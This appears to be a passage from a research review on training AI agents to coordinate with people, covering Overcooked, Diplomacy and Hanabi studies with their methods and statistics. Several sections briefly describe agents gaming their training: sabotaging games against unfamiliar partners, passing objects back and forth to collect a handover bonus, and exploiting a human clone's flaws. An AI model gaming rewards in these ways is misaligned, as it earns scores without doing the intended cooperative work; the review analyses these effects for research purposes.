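Without the weaker checkpoints, the score with the proxy fell by more than half. Training with a pool of only four runs and their checkpoints still produced 8.4 soups, compared with 4.7 from training with 32 finished agents. In this test, practising with unskilled partners mattered more than practising with partners who followed many different conventions. A finished partner always does its share, so an agent that trains only with finished partners never learns what to do when somebody stands idle in its way. Strouse and colleagues later found that people spend most of the game standing still.

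The score with the proxy levelled off at about 32 training runs, so the researchers used 32. Because they had tried six pool sizes, this choice could add at most $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6, bits of information about people.

### The study with people

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each of Carroll and colleagues' five kitchens, with the kitchens and partners in random order. After every two games, participants rated on a five-point scale which of their last two partners they preferred. They earned a fixed payment plus 10 cents per soup. The average bonus was $6.74, which works out to about 67 soups per person, or 3.4 per game, averaged across all the agents.

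The partners were the Fictitious Co-Play agent, a version trained without the weaker checkpoints, and three baselines. One baseline learned by self-play, and another by population play, in which 32 agents train with one another. The third was a best response to a human clone, as in Carroll and colleagues' study. The table shows how reliably the Fictitious Co-Play agent beat each of the others. A $t$ value is a difference divided by its standard error, so it doesn't show how many extra soups the team delivered.

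| Fictitious Co-Play compared with | Soups delivered | Participants' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | $t = 12.3$, $p < .001$ | $t = 4.9$, $p < .001$ |
| Population play | $t = 8.2$, $p < .001$ | $t = 2.5$, $p = .011$ |
| Best response to a clone | $t = 7.8$, $p < .001$ | $t = 2.0$, $p = .047$ |
| Version without weaker checkpoints | $t = 14.4$, $p < .001$ | $t = 3.0$, $p = .003$ |

The agent's advantage in score is solid, because the analysis allowed for differences between participants and the agent did as well as or better than the baselines in every kitchen. The evidence that participants preferred it to the clone-trained agent is much weaker, since a $p$-value of .047 would not remain significant after correcting for testing four pairs. In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, participants sometimes preferred a different agent.

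The results also include some evidence for using human data. The clone-trained agent delivered significantly more soups than the self-play agent. It did not differ significantly from the population-play agent in soups delivered, but people preferred it ($p = .003$). Training with a clone evidently gave it some quality that people liked but the score didn't measure.

The recorded games suggest why Fictitious Co-Play did well. Its agent moved more than the others in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, probably because it got stuck behind people less often. In kitchens with two pots, it used them slightly more evenly than people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. One participant said that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me".

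### A clone trained on two and a half games

The clone in this comparison learned from very little data. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games of 1,200 steps in each kitchen, and used half of the data for the training clone and half for the human proxy. That gave the clone about two and a half games per kitchen, compared with six to eight in Carroll and colleagues' study. Strouse and colleagues describe the difference as 12,000 steps per kitchen instead of 18,000, but five games of 1,200 steps make only 6,000 unless each player's moves count separately. Carroll and colleagues probably had about three times as much data per kitchen. The 32 self-play runs used 32 billion steps of simulated play.

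The clone might have been better with more recordings or better use of the same ones. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) proposes starting the human model from optimal play, so that it only has to learn from the recordings how people depart from that. The paper tested the idea with simulated people. In the original comparison's favour, Strouse and colleagues saw no noticeable difference in performance between their clones and the earlier ones, and they didn't need Carroll and colleagues' rule for freeing a stuck clone.

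A more serious problem is that the comparison changes two things at once. One agent trained with a single clone of human players, and the other with 96 simulated partners. A fairer test of human data would train an agent with many different clones. Strouse and colleagues mention that Knott and colleagues had already found that agents trained with several clones did better with unfamiliar artificial partners than agents trained with one, and they suggest trying this with people. The study by Strouse and colleagues shows that a large simulated pool beats one clone trained on a few minutes of play, but it doesn't show that human data is unnecessary.

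### Making partners differ on purpose

Fictitious Co-Play leaves the differences between its partners to chance. If 30 of the 32 runs happen to go clockwise, the agent gets little practice with the other direction. Later methods reward the partners for differing from one another.

Trajectory diversity, which Andrei Lupu and colleagues proposed in 2021, compares whole games. Let $p_i$ be the probability distribution over the games that partner $i$ produces, $\bar p$ the average of these distributions, and $H$ entropy. The basic measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

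$$D = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N H(p_i).$$

It is zero if all the partners produce the same games, and reaches its maximum of $\log N$ if no two partners could produce the same game.

Maximum-entropy population training, or MEP, works with single actions instead. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, use a version of its reward that is simple to state. Let $\bar\pi(a \mid o)$ be the average probability, over the whole population, of taking action $a$ after observation $o$. Each partner learns to maximise the expected total of

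$$r_t = r_t^{env} + \lambda\, r_t^{div}, \qquad r_t^{div} = -\log \max\left(\bar\pi(a_t \mid o_t), \epsilon\right),$$

where $r_t^{env}$ is the ordinary task reward, $\lambda$ sets the weight of diversity, and the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite. Suppose four of five partners always go clockwise and one always goes anticlockwise. Going clockwise then earns a bonus of $-\log 0.8 = 0.22$, while going anticlockwise earns $-\log 0.2 = 1.61$. The bonus pushes the population towards an even split.

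However, the bonus can be as high for partners who all act randomly as for partners who differ from each other. Five partners who all toss a coin at each junction have the same average policy as an even mixture of clockwise and anticlockwise partners, so both populations get the same average bonus of $\log 2$. Only the task reward favours partners who stick to a direction. Trajectory diversity subtracts each partner's own randomness, so identical coin-tossers score zero. Neither measure distinguishes differences that matter to a teammate, such as the direction of travel, from those that don't, such as which way a cook faces while waiting.

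*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) compares training partners by how well they play together. Each new partner must score well with itself and badly with the partners already in the pool. A partner can meet this requirement by recognising unfamiliar partners and deliberately sabotaging the game. To discourage this, the paper also starts some training games from positions reached by a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar partners, and rewards the new partner for playing well from there. In its Overcooked study, 25 paid participants played 20 games each with four agents in two settings. Eight people also played with a human expert, to show what a skilled human partner could achieve. The paper reports that its agent exceeded human-level performance, but a benchmark based on one expert and eight partners is weak.

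### Partners with preferences of their own

All these partners are trained to deliver as many soups as possible, though some are bad at it. A person may have other goals. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method could produce agents that work poorly with people if the reward doesn't match how people approach the task. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* introduces hidden-utility self-play (HSP) to address this problem.

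An HSP partner receives its own reward, such as $\sum_k w_k \phi_k$, where $\phi_k$ counts events like picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and $w_k$ is the reward or penalty for each one. A negative weight on picking up onions, for example, trains the partner to avoid them. HSP draws many sets of weights, trains each partner alongside a teammate rewarded only for the real score, and keeps a selection of partners whose games contain different mixtures of events. The final agent doesn't know the weights, so it has to infer a partner's goals from its behaviour.

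*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans*, the project's website, reports that 60 volunteers tested the method in five groups, one per kitchen. They first played freely to explore how the agents would behave, then tried to score as highly as possible. In the free stage, participants consistently preferred the HSP agent by a clear margin. People are most likely to try something eccentric in this stage, so the result fits the method's purpose. But the designers still chose the list of events, so a preference for one side of the kitchen will not appear in the pool if every event on the list concerns food.

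### GAMMA: the same method with simulated and human data

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) compares data sources more cleanly than Strouse and colleagues could. Its method, GAMMA, fits a generative model to recorded play and uses the model to generate new training partners. The recordings can come from simulated agents, people or both.

The model is a variational autoencoder. One network, the encoder, reads a recorded game $\tau$ and summarises the player's style as a short list of numbers $z$. Another, the decoder, predicts the player's next action from the game so far, $h_t$, and from $z$. The standard training objective for such a model is

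$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\left[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid h_t, z)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}\left(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,p(z)\right).$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second, with weight $\beta$, keeps the encoder's distribution $q(z \mid \tau)$ close to a simple fixed distribution $p(z)$. After training, the program can draw a new $z$ from $p(z)$ and have the decoder play in that style. The cooperating agent then learns a best response to many such partners, including some whose styles lie between those in the recordings. This turns a pool of 96 partners into a continuous range of styles, although some of them may not produce sensible cooking.

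The researchers applied GAMMA to simulated populations, including one from Fictitious Co-Play. They also fitted it to human games and used the result in place of the single clone in Carroll and colleagues' method. Because human data was limited, they also tried training the model first on simulated play and then on human data, updating either the decoder alone or the whole model.

People then played with nine agents in random order in two of the harder kitchens, Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. The results for each source were as follows:

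- With simulated play, training with generated partners improved on training with the original populations.
- With human play, the generative model improved on the single clone.
- With both, a small amount of human data, used to steer the generated partners towards human styles, improved the results further.

Some of the differences between agents were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't support a firm ranking of the sources. It does show that agents can gain more from human data than they did with the single-clone method, which the comparison with Fictitious Co-Play had left open. It also suggests that the two sources complement each other. Simulation can teach the model how to cook, and a few human games can indicate which styles are worth practising with.

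Later tests of GAMMA by other researchers have had mixed results. Sheng and Paleja fitted it to an MEP population and compared it with MEP itself. With partners played by a language model, GAMMA averaged 158.6 points and MEP 133.7. With ten people in a kitchen called Pipeline, MEP did better, scoring 217.0 points to GAMMA's 173.7. This version of GAMMA used no human data, so the result isn't evidence against the variants that do. It does suggest that generating new partners that fall between simulated ones doesn't reliably make them more like people.

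### What the pool may lack

All of these methods need the pool to contain something close enough to human behaviour for the agent to learn from. Suppose there are $n$ equally good conventions, each self-play run finds one at random, and a person follows one of them. The chance that none of $N$ runs found the person's convention is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^N.$$

With 32 runs and two conventions, the chance that no run learns the person's convention is about one in four billion. With 24 conventions, it is 26 per cent. Ten separate two-way choices produce 1,024 conventions, which raises it to 97 per cent. It would then take about 3,070 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of including the person's convention. Strouse and colleagues concede that complex games may need an unrealistically large pool of partners.

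The calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because if the ten choices are independent, an agent that has met both options for each may cope with a combination it has never seen. But it also assumes that self-play finds conventions at random, which is too optimistic. If each run finds the human convention with probability $p$, the chance that all $N$ runs miss it is $(1-p)^N$, and when $p$ is zero, more runs don't help. Nobody can estimate $p$ without data from people. Researchers can test an agent with artificial partners they kept out of training, but these may be missing the same human habits as the training partners. Testing with a human proxy requires recordings of people, and the proxy may miss some of what people do.

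Even a pool that contains the right convention may not be enough. The agent maximises its average score over the pool, so it may do worse with a rare partner in order to do better with common ones. It also has to recognise its partner's habits early enough to respond to them.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* shows how badly populations can cover even artificial partners. In one of its games, four agents start in the centre of a five-by-five grid and must each go to a different one of four destinations. They can divide the destinations among themselves in 24 ways. The paper trained each method ten times and compared average scores within and between runs:

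| Method | With itself | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 990 | 77 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 987 | 236 |
| MEP | 960 | 128 |
| GAMMA, simulated data | 943 | 146 |
| State blocking | 982 | 957 |

The method in the last row forces partners to find alternatives. It picks a state $\tilde s$ that agents have visited, such as a position on their usual route, and trains partners to avoid it. With one blocked state, a partner's reward for reaching state $s_{t+1}$ becomes

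$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \frac{\alpha}{\lVert s_{t+1} - \tilde s \rVert + \epsilon},$$

so the penalty grows as the partner gets closer, and $\alpha$ controls its strength. The real game doesn't change. A partner who must keep away from one corridor learns to use another, and the main agent, which isn't told about the penalty, practises with this partner as well as with copies of itself. Blocking the only source of onions would produce a useless partner, so the program estimates how much each block lowers the score and gradually chooses harmful ones less often.

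In Overcooked, state blocking had the best cross-play scores in all four kitchens in the main comparison. In Coordination Ring it averaged 316 points, compared with 166 for Fictitious Co-Play, 143 for MEP and 142 for GAMMA. Fictitious Co-Play beat the later MEP and GAMMA in all four kitchens, so rewarding diversity didn't reliably help. In Counter Circuit, removing the partners with blocked states cut state blocking's score from 168 to 38. The researchers tuned state blocking separately for each environment but ran the other methods with their original implementations, which probably widened the gap.

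In their study with 40 people, the state-blocking agent scored highest in all five kitchens. It also had the fewest collisions per soup and the highest ratings for smooth teamwork. These results suggest that detours resemble much of what makes people awkward partners in a small kitchen. Detours may be less useful for habits unrelated to routes, such as avoiding onions. In 2025, researchers varied the training situation in a different way, by changing the kitchen itself.

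### Steering a partner towards better teamwork

Sheng and Paleja doubt that any pool can cover all human behaviour, especially when a team has more than two members. They add two kinds of guidance to a diverse population. One is a reward, used while building the pool, for actions that make a teammate more likely to soon take a useful next step, such as picking up an onion the agent has just put down. This reward is meant to help agents discover long sequences of cooperative steps that earn no points until the end.

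They then train a network to judge, from the recent course of a game, how closely the current team resembles each team in the pool. If $p_t(m)$ is the estimated probability that the game so far, $h_t$, came from team $m$, and $S(m)$ is that team's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the current teamwork is

$$Q(h_t) = \sum_m p_t(m)\, S(m).$$

The final agent earns a bonus during training whenever $Q$ rises over the next few steps. Suppose the pool has a weak team with quality 0.4 and a strong one with quality 0.9. If a game resembles the weak team's play with probability 0.8, $Q$ is 0.5. If the agent's actions lower that probability to 0.3, $Q$ rises to 0.75, and the bonus is proportional to the increase of 0.25.

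Thirty people tested the method, ten playing alone with an agent and twenty playing in pairs with an agent as the third player. In Pipeline, where onions must pass through several hands before they reach a pot, the single players averaged 251.4 points with the steering agent, significantly more than with MEP ($p = .039$) or GAMMA ($p = .0039$). In the three-player version of Forced Coordination, the steering agent's teams averaged 479.1 points, against 435.1 for MEP and 423.0 for GAMMA ($p = .035$ for both). The researchers report no significant advantage in the other four combinations of kitchen and team size. The game waited for every player to move, which removed the time pressure that causes many collisions.

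Steering still has the coverage problem. The probabilities $p_t(m)$ always add up to 1, so a person who plays like none of the teams will still appear to resemble some of them. Sheng and Paleja recognise that the pool may lack the kinds of cooperation people prefer, in which case the agent can't steer towards those kinds.

### High scores without cooperation

Most of these studies judge an agent by its team's score. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AI conference AAAI, checked whether a high score means that the players are working together. It counted "constructive interdependencies", in which one player's action makes a teammate's later action possible and the object involved ends up contributing to the goal. Passing an onion across a counter counts if the onion goes into a soup, but not if the two players hand it back and forth.

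After a pilot with five people, the researchers tested four agents with 31 participants in two kitchens. Players can cook alone in Counter Circuit but not in Forced Coordination. The agents were trained with Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, HSP and COLE, another population method that concentrates on partners the agent cooperates with badly. The researchers also counted how often people created an opportunity to cooperate, for instance by putting an onion on the counter, and how often the agent didn't use it.

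| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive actions | Opportunities missed | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive actions | Opportunities missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

The correlation between score and constructive actions was 0.81 in Forced Coordination but only 0.19 in Counter Circuit. The first figure is less informative than it looks, because the score in Forced Coordination is practically a count of handovers. Each soup there needs three onions and a dish, and all four must cross the counter. At the usual 20 points per soup, COLE's score of 56.9 means 2.8 soups and 11.4 handovers, which is exactly the number in the table, and the other agents come almost as close.

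The result in Counter Circuit is more important, because people can evidently earn points beside an agent that ignores them. Such an agent isn't always a bad partner, since two cooks may reasonably choose to work separately. The measure may also overstate how often the agents refused to help, because a person may put down an onion only to free their hands.

A test with a scripted partner avoids that ambiguity. The partner kept putting onions on the counter for the agent to cook. The Fictitious Co-Play and HSP agents took none and scored zero. COLE scored 36 but averaged only 0.6 constructive actions per game, while following the same plan as its partner would have produced 4.4. Biswas and colleagues suggest that agents rarely explore cooperation in training when they can earn points without it. If few self-play agents learn to pass onions, the pool will contain few partners that expect it.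 Practising with untrained partners may make this worse, because the best response to a partner that does nothing useful is to do all the work alone.

The researchers added a bonus for constructive actions to the training reward, and the agents learned to cooperate more while scoring about as well as before. Sheng and Paleja found that rewarding handovers directly can lead agents to pass objects back and forth for the bonus. Biswas and colleagues don't count objects that return to the giver, which should remove that incentive, but they have not reported how well people work with the retrained agents.

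## 2021–2022: keeping agents close to recorded human play

A pool of simulated partners can miss more human habits in a larger game, and in the board game Diplomacy a player often has more than $10^{20}$ legal moves per turn. A Diplomacy agent trained without human data beat top human players in a two-player version of the game, but did poorly in the full seven-player game against opponents modelled on people. Over the next year, a closely connected group of researchers returned to recordings of human play, using them to penalise an agent, throughout training and play, for straying from what people do.

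### Diplomacy with and without human data

Diplomacy players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player wins by holding 18. Everyone writes their orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can hold its ground, move, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. All units are equally strong, so support often decides a fight, but it only works if it matches the supported unit's order exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to signal through their moves.

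If nobody wins, a player with $C_i$ centres scores $C_i^2 / \sum_j C_j^2$. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66, 23 and 11 per cent. Seven equally good players average 14.3 per cent each.

Only one player can win Diplomacy, but *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) points out that the game's design forces players to form alliances along the way. Two neighbours who both want to attack a third must settle who attacks, who supports, and where. Several answers may be equally good, as in the drivers' game, and the two players waste the turn if they choose different ones.

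In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, starting from randomly initialised networks. On each turn, one network proposes 50 candidate moves per player and another estimates the resulting final scores. The program computes an approximate equilibrium among the candidates, plays it, and trains both networks on the result. Because the proposals would miss many good moves, the program also randomly changes the orders of a few neighbouring units and keeps a change if it scores better.

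The two-player version, France against Austria, is zero-sum, so self-play has the same theoretical backing as in Go. Five strong players, one of them ranked first on webdiplomacy.net, played 26 games against DORA, which scored 87 per cent, or 78 per cent after the researchers corrected for luck in its own random choices. DORA was still some way from an equilibrium, since an opponent trained to exploit it won 90.5 per cent of the time.

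In the seven-player game, the researchers tested DORA only with other programs. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, had trained one of these, DipNet, on more than 150,000 human games. Another, SearchBot, uses networks trained on human games to look one turn ahead. In each test, one agent played with six copies of another:

| One agent | Six copies of | Average score of the one agent |
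|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another run | 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on the run |
| Agent started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

One DORA agent playing with six SearchBots scored below the average of 14.3 per cent, and one SearchBot playing with six DORA agents scored almost nothing. Agents from two runs of DORA also did badly with each other, although they had the same training. The researchers concluded that each run had probably settled into its own equilibrium, where outsiders do badly. But DORA's low score among the human-like SearchBots was probably also due partly to a lack of ordinary skill. An earlier version that didn't search for altered moves scored 3.5 per cent with SearchBot, and a little more training with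 that search raised its score to 8.0 per cent.

The agent in the last two rows began with networks trained on human games and then improved by self-play. It did far better than DORA with SearchBot, but the benefit of starting from human games faded with further training. Its score fell from 36.3 per cent after 50,000 training updates to 28.4 per cent after 300,000. It reached these scores only when the researchers made it choose its candidate moves during training from a fixed human policy. When they let the policy proposing those moves change too, the agent scored 20.5 per cent after 100,000 updates and 18.6 per cent after 300,000.

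### Penalising departures from an anchor policy

A more lasting remedy is to clone a policy from human data, leave it unchanged, and charge the agent for departing from it. The clone is the anchor policy, written $\tau$. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, measured the departure by the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

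This is zero if the agent's policy $\pi$ matches the anchor. It grows as the agent favours actions that the anchor rarely takes, and becomes infinite if the agent takes an action that the anchor gives zero probability.

Let $Q(a)$ be the estimated score after action $a$. In the method that Jacob and colleagues call piKL, the agent chooses $\pi$ to maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a) Q(a) - \lambda D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \tau),$$

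where $\lambda$ sets how much each unit of divergence costs. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\tau(a) \exp(Q(a)/\lambda)}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the numerators over all actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for $Q(a)$ and put the result into the objective, which becomes $\lambda \log Z - \lambda D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The agent can't affect $\log Z$, and the divergence is never negative, so the agent does best by making it zero.

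Suppose people choose one action 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, but the rarer action is worth 1.2 points and the common one only 1.0. The agent's behaviour depends on $\lambda$:

| $\lambda$ | Probability of the action people favour | Average value | Divergence from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.90 | 1.02 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.09 | 0.41 |
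| 0.05 | 0.14 | 1.17 | 1.58 |

The same $\lambda$ has a different effect in different games because it is measured in units of the score. Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1 and Hanabi scores from 0 to 25, so Hanabi agents need a much larger $\lambda$ to stay equally close to their anchor.

Some agents always take a single best action instead of drawing one at random. The divergence of a certain choice is $-\log \tau(a)$, so such an agent picks the action with the highest $Q(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a)$. It gives up action $a$ for action $b$ only if $b$ is better by more than

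$$\lambda \log \frac{\tau(a)}{\tau(b)}.$$

In the example, this is about $2.2\lambda$, so the agent switches to the rarer action once $\lambda$ falls below 0.09.

Researchers can apply the penalty during play or during training. In piKL, the agent estimates $Q$ by searching ahead on each turn and then uses the formula for $\pi^*$, without changing its networks. The alternative is to train a policy to minimise

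$$L(\pi) = -J(\pi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_h\left[D_{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid h) \,\|\, \tau(\cdot \mid h)\right)\right],$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the average score and $h$ ranges over the situations the agent meets. This takes longer to prepare but needs no search during play. AlphaStar, which reached expert level at the video game *StarCraft II* in 2019, had such a penalty, mainly to help it explore and keep its strategies varied. Later researchers have trained driving agents with one.

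Lerer and Peysakhovich's augmented self-play also combined reward with human-like behaviour, but it only rewarded an agent for matching recorded actions in recorded situations. The KL penalty applies in every situation, so it penalises the agent for departing from the clone's predictions even where nothing similar was recorded and those predictions may be little more than guesses.

If two actions have the same value, the exponential terms cancel and the agent follows the anchor exactly. The penalty therefore settles choices that the rules of a task leave open. But it doesn't always change the behaviour of two agents that have already settled on something else. Suppose two cars train together with an anchor that keeps left 90 per cent of the time, and both currently keep right. Both would be better off if they moved left together, whatever the size of the penalty. But a car that always takes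 one side loses a point by switching alone, so it switches only if $2.2\lambda$ exceeds 1, or $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.46. With a lighter penalty, the outcome depends on where training starts, which is a reason to start from human play as well as penalising departures from it.

### Stronger play that still resembles people's

Jacob and colleagues judged how human their agents were by how often the agents' most likely move matched the one a person had made. In chess and Go, they added search to policies cloned from human play. The standard method, Monte Carlo tree search, already contains an implicit penalty of nearly the same form when it starts from a cloned policy.

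Search made the clones stronger players and improved their accuracy at predicting human moves. Accuracy rose from 51.1 to 51.3 per cent for chess players rated around 1100, from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent for those around 1900, and from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent for professional Go players. The searching agents won more than 85 per cent of their games against the clones they were built on. The researchers suggest that stronger players plan further ahead, so a model that also plans can imitate them better than one that reacts only to the current position.

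Diplomacy is harder to search because all players move at once. For each player, piKL takes up to 30 moves that the clone considers likely. It then runs through the turn many times, adjusting each player's policy to what the others have done so far and penalising it for diverging from the anchor. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent predicted human moves as accurately as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much as the clone when playing with six clones. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it beat search without a penalty by about 5 per cent in score and about 6 per cent in prediction. In a more varied pool of eight agents, its gain in strength was modest, with an average of 32.9 per cent compared with 31.3 per cent for a search agent without a penalty.

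By comparison, DORA predicted only 29.1 per cent of human orders. The agent that started from human play predicted 37.8 per cent, so it had also drifted far from it.

The paper also proves that the average piKL policy ends up within a divergence of $D/\lambda$ from the anchor, where $D$ is the highest possible reward. This guarantee is weak at the settings used in practice. With $D = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the limit is 10, which would allow an agent to always choose an action that people choose once in 10,000 turns. The measured accuracy is much better evidence that the agents stay close to human play.

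In Hanabi, Jacob and colleagues cloned a policy from about 236,000 two-player games on Board Game Arena, with an average score of 15.88. Their search deals the agent plausible hands, tries every legal move, and lets the clone play out the rest of the game. The table shows what happened when both players searched:

| Agent | Human moves predicted | Average score in self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Clone without search | 63.6% | 8.81 |
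| Search, $\lambda = 2$ | 62.4% | 21.63 |
| Search, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 56.0% | 23.11 |
| Search without a penalty | 25.3% | 20.23 |

With $\lambda = 10$, the search agent predicted human moves almost as accurately as the clone and scored far higher, at 15.23. Removing the penalty lowered the accuracy, and it also lowered the score because each player's search assumed that the other would play like the clone. The penalty kept both players close enough to the clone for that assumption to be nearly true, and without it the assumption was badly wrong.

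When the clone drew its moves at random from its predictions, it averaged 7 points less than the people it had learned from. When it always took its most likely move, it averaged 19.72, almost 4 points more than they did, presumably because most blunders are particular to individual players and so are rarely the most likely move.

### A Diplomacy tournament with people

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) combined this penalty with DORA's training method. They trained an anchor policy to imitate the moves of the better half of rated players in roughly 46,000 games from webdiplomacy.net. Their agent, Diplodocus, starts from networks trained on those games and then trains further by self-play. Each turn's equilibrium calculation penalises all seven players for deviating from the anchor.

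A single $\lambda$ would model every player as equally close to human play, so the researchers used several. Each simulated player draws its $\lambda$ at random, which produces a mixture of typical players and stronger, less conventional ones. They trained Diplodocus-High with values of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with 0.0001 and 0.1. In the tests, both agents predicted other players' moves using a mixture of values from 0.0001 to 0.1, but chose their own moves with $\lambda = 0.0001$ after the first turn. That setting ties an agent only loosely to human play. It would give up a move that people prefer nine to one over an alternative if the alternative raised its expected score by 0.02 percentage points.

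The researchers ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people knew an agent was present but not which player it was. Four agents played 50 games each: the two versions of Diplodocus, DORA, and an agent trained as a best response to the human clone. The ranking covers the 43 participants, including the agents, who played at least five games. It adjusts for the strength of their opponents and the countries they played.

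| Agent | Average score and standard error | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| Best response to the clone | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

This is one of the few tests with people that included both a strong agent trained without human data and agents trained with it. DORA's result was mediocre but not disastrous. It scored 13 per cent, while the six people in its games averaged 14.5 per cent each, a difference well within the margin of error. Diplodocus-High scored about twice as much as DORA, and the 14-point gap is 2.8 times its standard error.

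The evidence for the penalty itself is weaker. Diplodocus-High led the best response to the clone by 4 points, with a standard error of almost 6, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament doesn't clearly show which is stronger. In games among artificial agents, the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28 and 29 per cent, and the best response averaged 18. But five of the eight agents in that pool planned with the same kind of penalty as Diplodocus, which may have favoured it. The tournament with people also left out the agent that starts from human play and then trains without a penalty. Human data evidently helped in this game, but the tournament doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the starting networks and how much from the penalty.

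Three expert players then reviewed seven games by each agent without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with, though they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, and another called it very weak.

The experts' comments on cooperation are more specific. One wrote that DORA seemed to "misjudge what humans are likely to do", for instance by repeatedly expecting a neighbour not to attack. Another said it attacked too many players at once and didn't consider that they would turn against it. The best response to the clone issued many support orders, some of them absurd, and one expert noted that offering to work with everyone amounts to offering nothing. Diplodocus-High often kept proposing the same alliance to a player who had declined it. An agent learns from its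 anchor what people usually do, but Diplodocus-High apparently didn't learn to revise its expectations of a particular player.

### The three steps of piKL3

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) brought the penalty back to a fully cooperative game, Hanabi. Its agent, piKL3, is meant to correct two known weaknesses of a best response to a human clone. The clone often plays worse than the people it imitates, and the agent can learn to exploit the clone's mistakes. piKL3 uses a penalty at three stages.

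1. **A better model of people.** The researchers cloned a policy from the Board Game Arena recordings. They then generated 250,000 new games in which both players searched with a penalty for leaving the clone. Each player's $\lambda$ came from a range centred on 1, 2, 5 or 10, which produced different levels of skill. A new network learned to imitate these games, with the level of skill as an extra input. It averaged between 21.81 and 22.66 points with itself, compared with 19.72 for the original clone.
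2. **A best response that keeps to human habits.** Another agent trained with that model as its partner. When it estimated the value of a position, it assumed that its next move would be the one with the highest $Q(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a)$, where $\tau$ is the original clone and $\lambda = 0.1$. With such a light penalty, the clone mainly decides between moves of nearly equal value.
3. **Search during the game.** A person may create a situation the agent never met in training, where its network could choose a terrible move. To catch such errors, piKL3 plays out 5,000 possible continuations per turn. Its anchor at this stage is the agent from step 2, not the human clone, and $\lambda = 2$ keeps it from overruling that agent unless the difference in score is large.

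The method uses the same symmetries as Other-Play in addition to human data. When cloning the original policy, the researchers randomly shuffled the five colours in each recorded game to get more training examples from the recordings.

The researchers compared piKL3 with an agent trained as a best response to the original clone, without any penalty. The best-response agent averaged 23.19 points with the clone, over 3 points more than the clone averaged with a copy of itself. They suspected that the agent was exploiting the clone's flaws, because it scored so high with a weak partner.

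### Testing piKL3 with Hanabi players

In the first experiment, 56 people of varied skill each played, in random order, one game with piKL3, one with the plain best response, and one with a human expert who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. All players had random usernames, and the agents paused before moving so that their speed wouldn't give them away. Losing all three lives meant a score of zero.

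| Participants | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| 2 newcomers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The difference between the two agents is not significant, as Hu and colleagues note. It comes to 25 points over 56 games, and the two newcomers account for 20 of those points. The plain best response did slightly better with beginners and intermediate players, who made up most of the sample.

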